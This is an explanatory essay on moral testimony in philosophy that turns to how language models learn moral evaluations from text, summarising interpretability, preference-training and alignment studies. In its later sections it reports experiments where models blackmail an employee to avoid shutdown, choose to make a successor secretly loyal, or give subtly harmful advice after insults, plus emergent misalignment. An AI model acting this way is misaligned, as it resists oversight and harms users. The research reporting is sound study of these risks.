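Yet Howell notes that deference seems even worse on questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. Sliwa argues that this is because anyone who has to ask is alarmingly ignorant, though asking is then the best thing he can do. Fileva objects that this leaves hardly any questions on which deference would be fine, since deferring on easy questions reveals ignorance and the hard ones are controversial.

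But some of Sliwa's examples fall in between. Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more towards their wedding than Sara's. Because they would benefit if the answer were yes, they distrust their own reasoning and take a friend's word for it. That seems reasonable, but it would make little sense if nobody could learn about fairness from what other people tell them.

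### Knowing without understanding

Other pessimists grant that the woman may now know that eating meat is wrong, but say that she doesn't understand why. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes this understanding as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, including in similar cases. Suppose someone offers the woman meat grown from cells in a factory. She can't tell from her friend's verdict whether eating it is wrong too. It may be fine if eating meat is wrong only because animals suffer, but may not be if it is wrong because of the energy it takes to produce.

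Hills's argument depends on two further claims. The first is that people acquire these abilities through practice, so nobody can gain them just by being told what is right. The second is that the abilities matter morally, because an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest acts rightly but earns no moral credit. Hills thinks a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right also falls short, even if he means well.

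Critics have questioned both steps. A friend can say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, and Sliwa sees no reason why a listener couldn't learn to explain its wrongness from that. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that people can gain understanding from testimony when speaker and listener cooperate. This suggests that a woman who has heard only a verdict lacks understanding because she was told too little, not because she heard it from someone else.

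In discussing moral worth, Howell imagines two people who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally does so because lying is wrong. Sally seems to act for the right reason, even though she too learned this rule from the priest. Hills could answer that the right reason is whatever makes lying wrong, such as the harm it does to trust, and that Sally can't name it.

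Fileva's broader objection is that people often rely on moral intuitions they can't explain. Many would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. They struggle to say what the difference is, and few philosophers think they must drop these judgements until they can explain it. A lack of understanding therefore doesn't explain why relying on a friend seems worse than relying on a hunch. Hills accepts that a person with poor moral judgement may do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice.

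### Google Morals

Howell imagines a phone app called Google Morals that answers any moral question as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Nobody thinks less of people for relying on Google Maps, but Howell thinks there would be something wrong with a person who simply believed Google Morals. He compares several characters to find out what it is.

| Character | How they reach their moral views | Do they understand why the views are true? |
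|---|---|---|
| Sam | Can argue equally well for two rival theories, and asks the app which is true | Yes |
| Urkel | Has no moral intuitions, so gets basic judgements from the app and reasons from them | Yes |
| Alastair | Reasons skilfully from his own intuitions but makes a subtle mistake | No, because his view is false |
| Ursula | Reliably feels and does the right thing but leaves the explanations to others | No |

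Howell finds something admirable in Alastair and Ursula that Sam and Urkel lack, so understanding can't be the only thing that deference leaves out. He proposes virtue as the missing element. A virtue such as generosity is a lasting disposition in which beliefs, feelings and actions support one another. A belief taken from an app does not come from such a disposition and need not produce one. A person can therefore learn that she ought to give to the poor, and even do it, while resenting it.

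He does not conclude that she should have refused to ask. The fault is in her, not in the asking, and some of it may have been there before she asked. Someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad probably lacks the feelings that make the answer obvious to most people.

Hills replies that a belief taken on trust may fit well with a person's other beliefs and may be the first step towards better judgement. Beliefs not taken on trust can be just as isolated, since a person might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Howell himself says that young children must defer to others to become moral agents. Fileva adds that a way of forming a belief can be less than ideal and still be acceptable.

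The virtue argument is more convincing against a habit of taking moral views on trust than against doing so once. A generous woman who takes one view on trust can connect it to everything else she cares about, but someone who looked up every answer would get little practice in noticing when people need help.

### The missing feeling

Much of what Howell finds missing is feeling and motive. Some philosophers think that this alone explains what is odd about moral deference. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

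1. A moral judgement involves a feeling or motive, such as guilt, anger or reluctance to do the act.
2. A bare verdict from someone else cannot give a person that feeling or motive, or at least not easily or on good grounds.
3. So a person who takes a moral view on trust either does not fully make the judgement, or makes it without the feeling that should go with it.

How much this proves depends on what "involves" means. Non-cognitivists think a moral judgement is itself a desire-like state, so without the feeling the woman has not made the judgement. On hybrid theories, a judgement combines a belief with a feeling, and she has only the belief. Some realists could say the judgement is a belief that a certain feeling is fitting, for example that people who eat meat deserve blame. The woman can believe this on her friend's word and still feel no blame. Fletcher argues that any of these views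 can explain the oddness, so realists can answer McGrath's puzzle without giving up moral facts.

Another version starts from motivational internalism, the thesis that moral beliefs necessarily come with some motivation. *Internalism and pessimism* (2019) argues that testimony may transmit knowledge but cannot warrant motivational states such as moral emotions. This creates a presumption against moral deference, which stronger considerations can override.

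Fletcher supports the second premise with two cases. In one, somebody says that her cousin did something immoral but is interrupted before she can say what. Her listener can believe it, but he will struggle to be angry with the cousin, because anger is a response to what a person did and he doesn't know what that was. In the other case, from McGrath, a person knows all the relevant facts about the death penalty and thinks it acceptable, then changes her mind only because a friend disagrees. Her feelings seemed to her to fit the facts, and since the facts haven't changed, her feelings probably won't either, just as a dish that tastes disgusting to someone still does after a critic praises it.

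This account also explains why deference seems odd on some subjects outside morality. It is strange to believe that a painting is beautiful or that a person is lovable just because Ruth says so, but it is normal to learn from her that the Spanish word *soñoliento* means "sleepy". Judgements of beauty and lovability are closely connected to feelings, unlike judgements about what a word means.

The first premise is open to counterexamples. Fileva points out that a person can judge that a distant disaster is terrible without being upset by it, and nobody thinks the judgement is faulty for that reason. Howell discusses Kant's example of a man whose grief has ended his sympathy for others, but who still helps them out of duty. The man has a motive but not the usual feeling. This suggests that a moral judgement needs at most some motivation, and perhaps only the belief that a feeling would be fitting.

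A person's moral beliefs can also fail to match her feelings when she reaches them by her own reasoning. Fletcher accepts that someone who argues herself into thinking that eating meat is wrong may still be unable to blame those who eat it. The argument therefore depends on the second premise to show why this mismatch is especially likely when she accepts another person's verdict.

### Causing a feeling and justifying it

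The second premise combines two questions, whether words can cause a feeling and whether they can justify it. A drug might cause someone to be furious with a man who has done nothing wrong, but it wouldn't justify the anger. Fletcher makes this distinction in a footnote, where he accepts that telling people an attitude would be desirable may sometimes cause them to have it, and denies only that they can rationally form it on that basis alone.

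Experiments on instructed threat learning bear on the first question. Warnings alone made people sweat and startle more, so words can produce an emotional response. But new instructions did not always change the startle response immediately. These results fit Fletcher's weaker claim, that forming moral feelings on someone's word is difficult, better than the stronger claim that it is impossible.

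But these experiments did not test verdicts given without reasons, because the warnings told participants what harm to expect. A similar moral statement would be "the pigs on this farm are in pain", which gives a reason and which pessimists do not object to. "Eating meat is wrong" is more like telling participants that the blue square is bad without mentioning a shock. Fear for oneself also differs from guilt and blame, which are responses to what somebody has done. Hearing an adult call the aliens' acts disgusting was closer to the moral case, but the children's answers show only what they judged, not what they felt.

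A better test would use an unfamiliar practice. A trusted source would tell some people only that the practice is wrong and would also tell others why. Researchers could then measure how angry each group became and how much they would give up to avoid taking part.

No such measurement could settle the second question. Fear is reasonable when there is good evidence of danger, and a reliable warning is such evidence, so it can justify fear as well as cause it. If indignation is a reasonable response to wrongdoing, it is not obvious why a reliable verdict that someone did wrong couldn't justify indignation in the same way.

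Pessimists can answer that a listener who hears "danger" knows to fear some harm, while one who hears "wrong" doesn't know whether to be indignant about cruelty, theft or a broken promise. According to Fileva, the philosopher David Enoch makes a similar point. Someone who defers may be outraged that a war is unjust, but people expect her to be outraged at the particular things that make it unjust.

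If this answer is right, the woman needs to be told more, but she doesn't necessarily need experience. Her friend could describe a sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in. The woman would then have something to be indignant about and a reason for it, even if she had never seen a farm. The argument about motives therefore shows a limit on bare verdicts, but it doesn't show that people can't learn from others to care about things they have never experienced.

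### The risk of relying on oneself

Even if deference leaves something out, refusing to defer can be worse. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and so ought to defer to someone more likely to be right when that would minimise the risk. Suppose the woman is right about such questions seven times in ten and her friend nine times in ten. By following her own judgement, she would make three mistakes in ten instead of one.

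Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, make a similar argument against pessimists using the case of Gillian, who runs aground on an island at war. She must decide whether to shoot an islander who may mean to kill her. She can carry a device that displays a moral expert's beliefs, or take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning. The expert is more likely to be right. A strict pessimist would have to recommend the pill, and so accept a greater chance of error with someone's life at stake. Reisner and Van Weelden are arguing against the view that an expert's word gives no reason to believe a moral claim. They leave open the possibility that there is always some reason against deferring, which better reasons can outweigh.

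Enoch's argument strongly supports acting on the friend's view, but it may not show that the woman should believe it. Howell distinguishes believing a view from acting as if it were true, as when a man wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about how it looks. The woman could stop eating meat in case it is wrong and remain undecided about whether it is. Howell suspects that this kind of deference is more problematic in morality than in dress, but it would reduce her risk of doing wrong as much as believing her friend would.

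### Revising a view on someone's word

Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a position between optimism and pessimism. On this view, a woman who has never thought about whether eating meat is wrong should not base an opinion on her friend's word. But if she has thought about it and concluded that eating meat is fine, she can take her friend's disagreement as a sign that she may have reasoned badly, and become less confident or suspend judgement.

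Lee and colleagues call this higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she has handled her other evidence. If one of ten diners calculates his share of the bill as £17.88 and the other nine get £17.99, he should doubt his sum. Losing confidence does not add a new moral view, so a pessimist who thinks new views need understanding or feeling has no reason to object to it.

This position works well when two people are equally good judges. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, they reached their views independently, and neither answer was more likely beforehand. Their disagreement makes the two answers equally likely, so the woman should suspend judgement. But if her friend is instead right 90% of the time, the odds are almost four to one that eating meat is wrong. The evidence that should make her doubt her own view now favours the opposite view, and a pessimist has to explain why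 she should give up her own view without adopting her friend's.

Lee and colleagues also tentatively suggest that the speaker's conduct matters. In their example, Sally and Bertie are equally reliable moral judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie lives on steak and invests in factory farming. They think Sally's word should count for more, perhaps because the purpose of moral discussion is to get people to act rightly together and not only to agree. Not everyone shares this intuition. If Bertie really is as reliable as Sally, his word is equally good evidence. People may discount it because they find it hard to believe that someone who behaves like him could be so reliable.

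### Why a community might discourage deference

Fileva thinks the accounts based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy fail because they focus only on individual believers. In Western societies, people expect every adult to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. Fileva calls this collective moral governance. A person who leaves her moral thinking to someone else doesn't contribute to it. This would explain why people accept a moral view based on an intuition the person can't explain, but not one taken from someone else, which only repeats what is already in the discussion. Nobody expects physics to go better if everyone has a say, so deferring to physicists is fine.

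If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than an expert who is right 90% of the time. A majority of five such people would be right only about 84% of the time, so they would do better to follow the expert. If ten of the eleven simply copy the other one, the group is right only 70% of the time. Real groups also gain less than fully independent ones, because people with similar upbringings tend to make the same mistakes.

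Fileva's account implies that whether deference seems odd depends partly on the community. Communities that look to scripture or elders for moral guidance may see nothing wrong with it. The account also explains why people discourage a habit of deferring, without showing that any particular belief is defective. The woman could think hard about meat, tell others what she finds persuasive, and still take her friend's word if she can't reach a conclusion herself.

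### What an unlived experience would be worth

Optimists about testimony can still think that experience matters. Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's list of abilities cannot explain why first-person experience is important in reaching moral understanding. L. A. Paul makes a related argument about a person's own good in *Transformative Experience* (2014).

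One of Paul's main examples is the choice of whether to have a child. A woman would usually choose by comparing how good each life would be for her, which depends partly on what it would be like to live it. Paul argues that a person can't know what some experiences are like, such as tasting durian, until she has them. Having a child may also change what the woman cares about, so she can't be sure she will keep her present preferences. Paul thinks that other parents' descriptions of their lives don't tell her what being a parent would be like for her.

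Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that a woman deciding whether to have a child doesn't need to know what parenthood is like, because she can rely on what others say about how good it is. Richard Pettigrew suggested treating the value of an unknown experience like any other uncertain quantity. Suppose seven in ten parents who resemble the woman rate parenthood 10 points better than remaining childless, and the other three rate it 5 points worse. Its expected value for her, relative to remaining childless, is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, and she can use that figure without being able to imagine being a parent.

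This is a good answer to the claim that she can't choose rationally, if she can find people enough like her. It deals less well with the change in what she cares about. The ratings come from people whom parenthood may have changed, and a woman who now cares most about her work may not want to become someone who would gladly give it up. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that new life and its preferences would be like.

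Fletcher thinks deferring to others about one's own good is odd for the same reason as deferring to them about morality. People readily take a doctor's word on how to become healthier. It is stranger to take the doctor's word that they would be better off giving up athletic success for better health, because this is a claim about what they should value. Similarly, a mother may convince a friend that she would find parenthood exhausting and be glad of it. The friend can believe this, and even decide to have a child because of it, before she feels any wish for one.

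## How language models acquire evaluations from text

A woman who believes what her mother tells her about parenthood can also draw on other experiences that have exhausted her or made her happy. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns almost entirely from text. Yet when asked whether it is wrong to sell fake medicine to cancer patients, it will say yes and explain why.

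Such an answer can involve three abilities. A model can represent that people call something bad, meaning that its internal state differs between acts people condemn and acts they don't. It can judge the act bad when someone asks. And it can act on that judgement, for example by refusing to write an advertisement for the medicine. A model might predict exactly what a vegetarian would write about a burger and still answer that eating meat is fine, much as a girl can know that her friend condemns it without agreeing. A model might also condemn blackmail in conversation and then blackmail someone while running a company's email account. Whether any of these abilities counts as valuing is a separate question.

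### From predicting words to tracking condemnation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. It reads a passage and gives every possible next word, or part of a word, a probability. The training program compares this prediction with the word that actually came next and calculates a loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

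It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in whatever direction would have made the loss smaller.

Suppose the text is "He sold fake medicine to cancer patients. When his sister found out, she was horrified." Raising the probability of "horrified" from 2% to 30% reduces the model's loss on that word from 3.9 to 1.2. To improve, the model has to use what the man did as well as the words "cancer", "patients" and "sister", because if he had raised money for the patients, "proud" would be a better guess. Distinguishing these acts also helps it predict whether the police arrive in the next paragraph, and whether the neighbours thank the man or avoid him. An internal signal for "people would condemn this" is useful for all these predictions, so training tends to produce one even though nobody has labelled any act as wrong.

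The model also has to predict who condemns what. A post about burgers continues differently on a vegetarian forum than in a butcher's newsletter, and a good model needs to predict both without adopting either view. The prediction error measures only how well the model predicts the words, so it doesn't depend on whether patients in a story live or die, as long as the model predicts the sentence reporting the outcome equally well.

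### Finding an evaluative direction

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a signal of condemnation by giving the model two sets of sentences and subtracting one average from the other:

direction = average activations for condemned acts − average activations for comparison acts

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the condemned acts average (3, 5) and the comparison acts average (1, 2), subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, 3). To score a new sentence, researchers multiply its activations by the matching numbers in the direction, add the results and divide by the direction's length, √13. A sentence with activations (3, 4) scores (6 + 12) ÷ 3.6, or about 5, and one with (2, 1) scores about 1.9, so the first is more like the condemned acts.

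A score of this kind shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is answering:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

If the answers change in the expected way, the direction has some influence on them. Researchers also need to check whether unrelated abilities have changed, since a strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a model.

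Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied this method to seven pretrained models and to versions of those models trained further to follow instructions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In every model, they calculated a direction for each of these five concerns, using about 200 short scenarios per concern. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels.

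In all seven pretrained models, posts about each concern scored higher on the matching direction than other posts, so moral structure is present before any later training. But the separation was often weak, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even though Yu and colleagues used the layer where it was largest. Some of the separation may also reflect subject matter, since stories about sanctity tend to mention bodies and food, and those about authority, parents and bosses.

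Later training changed this structure differently across models. It made posts about care stand out more in the smaller of two Llama models from Meta, but reduced the separation for all five concerns in a small Qwen model from Alibaba. In the small Llama model, a direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers after pretraining but in only 4% after further training.

When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activations along one of the directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire changed in step with the strength of the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Small pushes left the models' general knowledge intact. The internal signal therefore affects the judgements a model gives, which connects the first ability with the second, but the questionnaire did not test what a model would do.

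### Judgements that nobody taught directly

A pretrained model may represent more about morality than its answers show. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four pretrained models on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." When asked directly whether each claim was true, the smallest Llama model did only slightly better than guessing.

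They then used a method that looks for a coherent set of answers. It starts with random true-or-false labels on a few claims, then proposes a label for another claim or changes an existing one. It keeps the change if the model can predict each label better from all the others and the labels don't contradict one another. It occasionally keeps a worse label to avoid getting stuck. After many rounds, the labels agreed with human judgements at least 81% of the time in all four models, although the method had used no human labels.

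The method used human judgements indirectly, because people wrote the text the models learned from. Some of the test material comes from existing collections of moral questions, and the models may have read similar discussions in pretraining. The result is still good evidence that a model can represent what people condemn even when it answers direct questions about it poorly.

Performance was weakest on questions about how pleasant an experience was. In one, a man plays hide and seek with his little brother, and the model has to choose whether the afternoon was more pleasant if the boy giggled every time or if he got tired enough to nap. Guessing would score 50% on such questions. The method scored only 60% in two small models and 82% in the largest. The same two small models scored 86% and 96% on everyday questions of right and wrong. People write a great deal about whether acts such as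 feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat are wrong, and probably much less about which of two pleasant experiences was better.

Models could also do well by repeating verdicts they have read. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *One Model, Many Morals* by searching a model's public training text for phrases from 26,382 of its English answers to moral questions. Only about 3.1% of the words and word pieces in the answers were in matching passages, and correct answers contained no more copied text than incorrect ones. The search found only exact matches, so it would have missed paraphrased verdicts.

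Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining. This fits the idea that moral content enters early, but pretraining also supplies by far the most text, so most matches would come from there anyway. Farid and colleagues add that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

### When moral good leaks into other kinds of good

The word "good" applies to deeds, sentences and watches, and a model that learns from text might not distinguish these uses. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this by varying moral and economic value separately. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very bad to very good, and added an object unrelated to the act. In one, the narrator notices the nurse's watch while donating a kidney to save a stranger. The watch is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

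The 68 sentences paired each act with four objects. Human moral ratings of the acts had almost no correlation with the objects' actual prices (r = 0.05). In one small Qwen model, however, ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the human moral ratings and at no more than 0.30 with the prices. The influence went only one way, since the price of the watch did not affect the model's moral ratings.

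Grammar ratings showed a similar effect. The same model gave −3.77 out of 10 for grammar to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. The rarity of the sentences doesn't seem to explain this, because the moral and grammar ratings were still correlated when Cho and colleagues chose sentences that were equally predictable to the model whatever their grammar.

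They also reversed the part of the model's activations that lay along the moral direction. In the layer where this worked best, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, because the moral signal had been interfering with the economic judgement. However, removing the signal had not given reliable results in their checks, which makes the intervention harder to interpret.

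People never rated these sentences for economic value, so the figure of 0.05 doesn't show how well people would have done. The models were also rating whole sentences, and a kidney donation might reasonably seem worth more than a watch. The grammar comparison is more convincing because people did rate the same sentences for grammar, and their ratings were unrelated to the morality of the acts.

Cho and colleagues found little or no confusion between moral and economic value in the largest commercial models, but did find it in some smaller versions. Pretrained models already had overlapping directions for the different kinds of value, so later training isn't needed to produce the overlap.

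### Preference training

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons between answers. In this preference training, a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The judge can be a person, or another model applying written standards. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the judge will prefer one answer:

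P(A preferred to B) = σ(score A − score B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the probability is about 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the judges' choices more probable. Each choice changes the gap between the two answers' scores in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave that choice. If the model gave answer A a probability of 0.82, the change is proportional to 0.18 when the judge picks A, and to 0.82 in the other direction when the judge picks B. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more, as a surprising outcome produces more learning in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Only the gap affects the predicted choice, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The comparisons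 teach the reward model which of two answers is better, but not the point at which an answer becomes bad.

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually while limiting how far it can move from its starting point. (Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.)

The training signal is a judgment about text. If a judge prefers "Keep her away from the stove" to "Let her find out for herself", the model becomes more likely to write the first sentence. Neither the judge nor the model has to touch a stove. If the judge prefers bad advice about burns, the model will learn to give it.

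The result also depends on whose verdicts developers use. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. On average, the models rated violations of care and fairness as worse than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. Larger and more capable models generally differed more from the Americans. Models from the same company tended to be similar, which would fit preference training being the cause, but Kirgis could not tell which stage of training had caused the differences.

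### Judgements that shift with irrelevant text

If a model has a settled view, an unrelated story shouldn't change it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages before moral questions in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. The researchers left out events such as a death in the family, which could excuse somebody from ordinary duties.

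Reading an unpleasant passage made a small Llama model more than 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant and neutral passages also made it less likely to do so, so much of the drop came from putting any story before the question. Across the models, unpleasant passages lowered the rate of moral choices by up to a little over 10 points compared with neutral ones.

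This is still a large effect for something irrelevant. A description of a smell may have influenced some models more than the foul-smelling room influenced children's judgements of the aliens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model that Shaw and colleagues tested, was less affected. Unpleasant passages did not reliably change its judgements of other people's behaviour, although they did affect its own choices in clear-cut cases.

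How closely models' judgements match those of native speakers also depends on the language of the question. Farid and colleagues compared models' answers with judgements from native speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

### Documents that change what models do

Most of these experiments collected ratings or opinions from models. Researchers have also tested whether text alone can change how a model behaves. Some of that text describes AI systems, and a model pretrained on text about scheming machines might later behave like them.

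In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between pairs of actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself.

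| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and their effect extended to situations the added documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to other situations.

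All four models then went through the same further training, including preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. But the model with bad examples also did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

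These were small models, and the cost of pretraining meant that there was only one of each kind. Picking one of two described actions is also closer to judging than to acting. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a more demanding test, in which a model runs the email account of a fictional company. The model discovers that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can then send a blackmail message.

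In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training with rewards.

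Kutasov and colleagues also compared examples of good behaviour with and without reasons. An earlier version of Claude behaved badly in 22% of trials across three tests of this type. After training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a similar temptation, the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for turning it down, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples filtered with Anthropic's preference model, a reward model, worked even less well than the examples without reasons. The researchers think the preference model's scores were a poor guide to proper behaviour in these situations.

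Including reasons in the training text lowered the rate, which philosophers who doubt moral testimony might welcome, but this does not show that the model understood the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a trained model could give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself. It had learned a description of Claude's values without fully adopting them.

The reasons given for a set of examples can also determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a love of affordable things, and the second's by a love of American things. After training, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport,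 while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

Like the father's complaints about mud, the cheese conversations fitted more than one rule, and the documents settled which one the model learned.

Li and colleagues then trained models on documents about why an AI should accept being replaced, followed by ordinary conversations that fitted those documents. In tests like the email one, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. The documents or the conversations alone had much less effect. However, with enough conversations that included written reasoning, one of the models did about equally well without the documents. Li and colleagues caution that the advantage of adding the documents might disappear in models that receive much more training on such conversations.

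Other work suggests that documents can shift a model's attitudes towards particular groups. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that descriptions of the people who use AI systems can change how much a model trusts others and cooperates with them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes about 2,200 training documents that link compassion for sentient beings with being a helpful AI assistant. Appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective at increasing compassion.

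### Learning from characters in stories

A model can also pick up a preference that nobody states. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with either a spreadsheet or an emotional problem. In one set, the helper's body language, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard, suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. The helper never mentioned this dislike and always gave good advice. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated the preference.

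After training, the model had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them. This resembles learning by watching others, except that the model learned only from text. Its choices also don't show that spreadsheets had become unpleasant for it.

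Stories can teach harmful behaviour too. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations when the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories.

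The model copied a harmless quirk, such as suddenly talking about bees, in about 50% of conversations when the quirk belonged to helpful characters, but in only about 10% when it belonged to dismissive ones.

In stories about whether to give priority to future generations or to people alive today, the model also moved towards whichever view the characters from elite universities defended. When those characters favoured future generations, 54.8% of its answers to open questions did too, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random. *Story Imprinting* suggests that this happens because a model's idea of an AI assistant resembles a graduate of an elite university. The model might instead be deferring to prestigious sources, but the paper cites work by Slocum and colleagues in which a source's credibility made little difference to whether models came to believe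 factual claims.

### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing unsafe computer code, also behaved badly in unrelated ways, for example by giving malicious advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it occurs in many kinds and sizes of model, but researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far.

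One explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model how villains talk and behave, and the new examples make it more likely to play one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives causal evidence for this. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's activations connected with such a persona. After ordinary training on the narrow task, 27.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with none when the researchers removed these directions throughout training. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful training also produced misaligned answers.

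The directions overlapped with one for the model's normal role as an assistant, but the result was the same after the researchers took out the overlap, and the answers became more coherent. This suggests that the result didn't come simply from disrupting that role. Removing the same directions from the training updates instead of the activations changed nothing.

Others think the model infers an intention from the examples, since someone who keeps putting security holes into code probably means harm, or that the training process itself is the cause. Cho and colleagues suggest that different kinds of badness are already close together in a model's activations, so training a model towards one also moves it towards the others. They have not yet tested this, but it would fit a finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) that a model's activations before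 the narrow training partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

Good examples in pretraining do not seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model from it.

The size of the problem is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes research in which the measured rate of misalignment for the same answers changed substantially depending on the judge or the cut-off score. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish harmful intent from a general loss of ability. If a model trained on bad code recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, it may be acting like a villain or may just have become worse at answering questions.

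## Does valuing require felt experience?

A language model that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine can't swallow the pills itself. A girl who hears that the stove burns can touch it, and she already knows from other injuries what pain is like. This difference suggests an argument that people can come to value things through words and language models can't:

1. Words give a person a value by calling up an outcome that already matters to that person.
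2. Nothing matters to a language model apart from what text and training scores have put there.
3. So a model's evaluations are reports of human values and not values of its own.

The argument has some appeal because it explains how a sentence alone can make a person sweat. But its conclusion doesn't follow from its two premises without a further assumption about what it takes to value something.

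### How a word can trigger an old reaction

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposed a mechanism that would make the first premise roughly true. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two parts. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that evolution built in, such as disliking pain or tensing up when something scuttles past. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns about the world during a person's lifetime.

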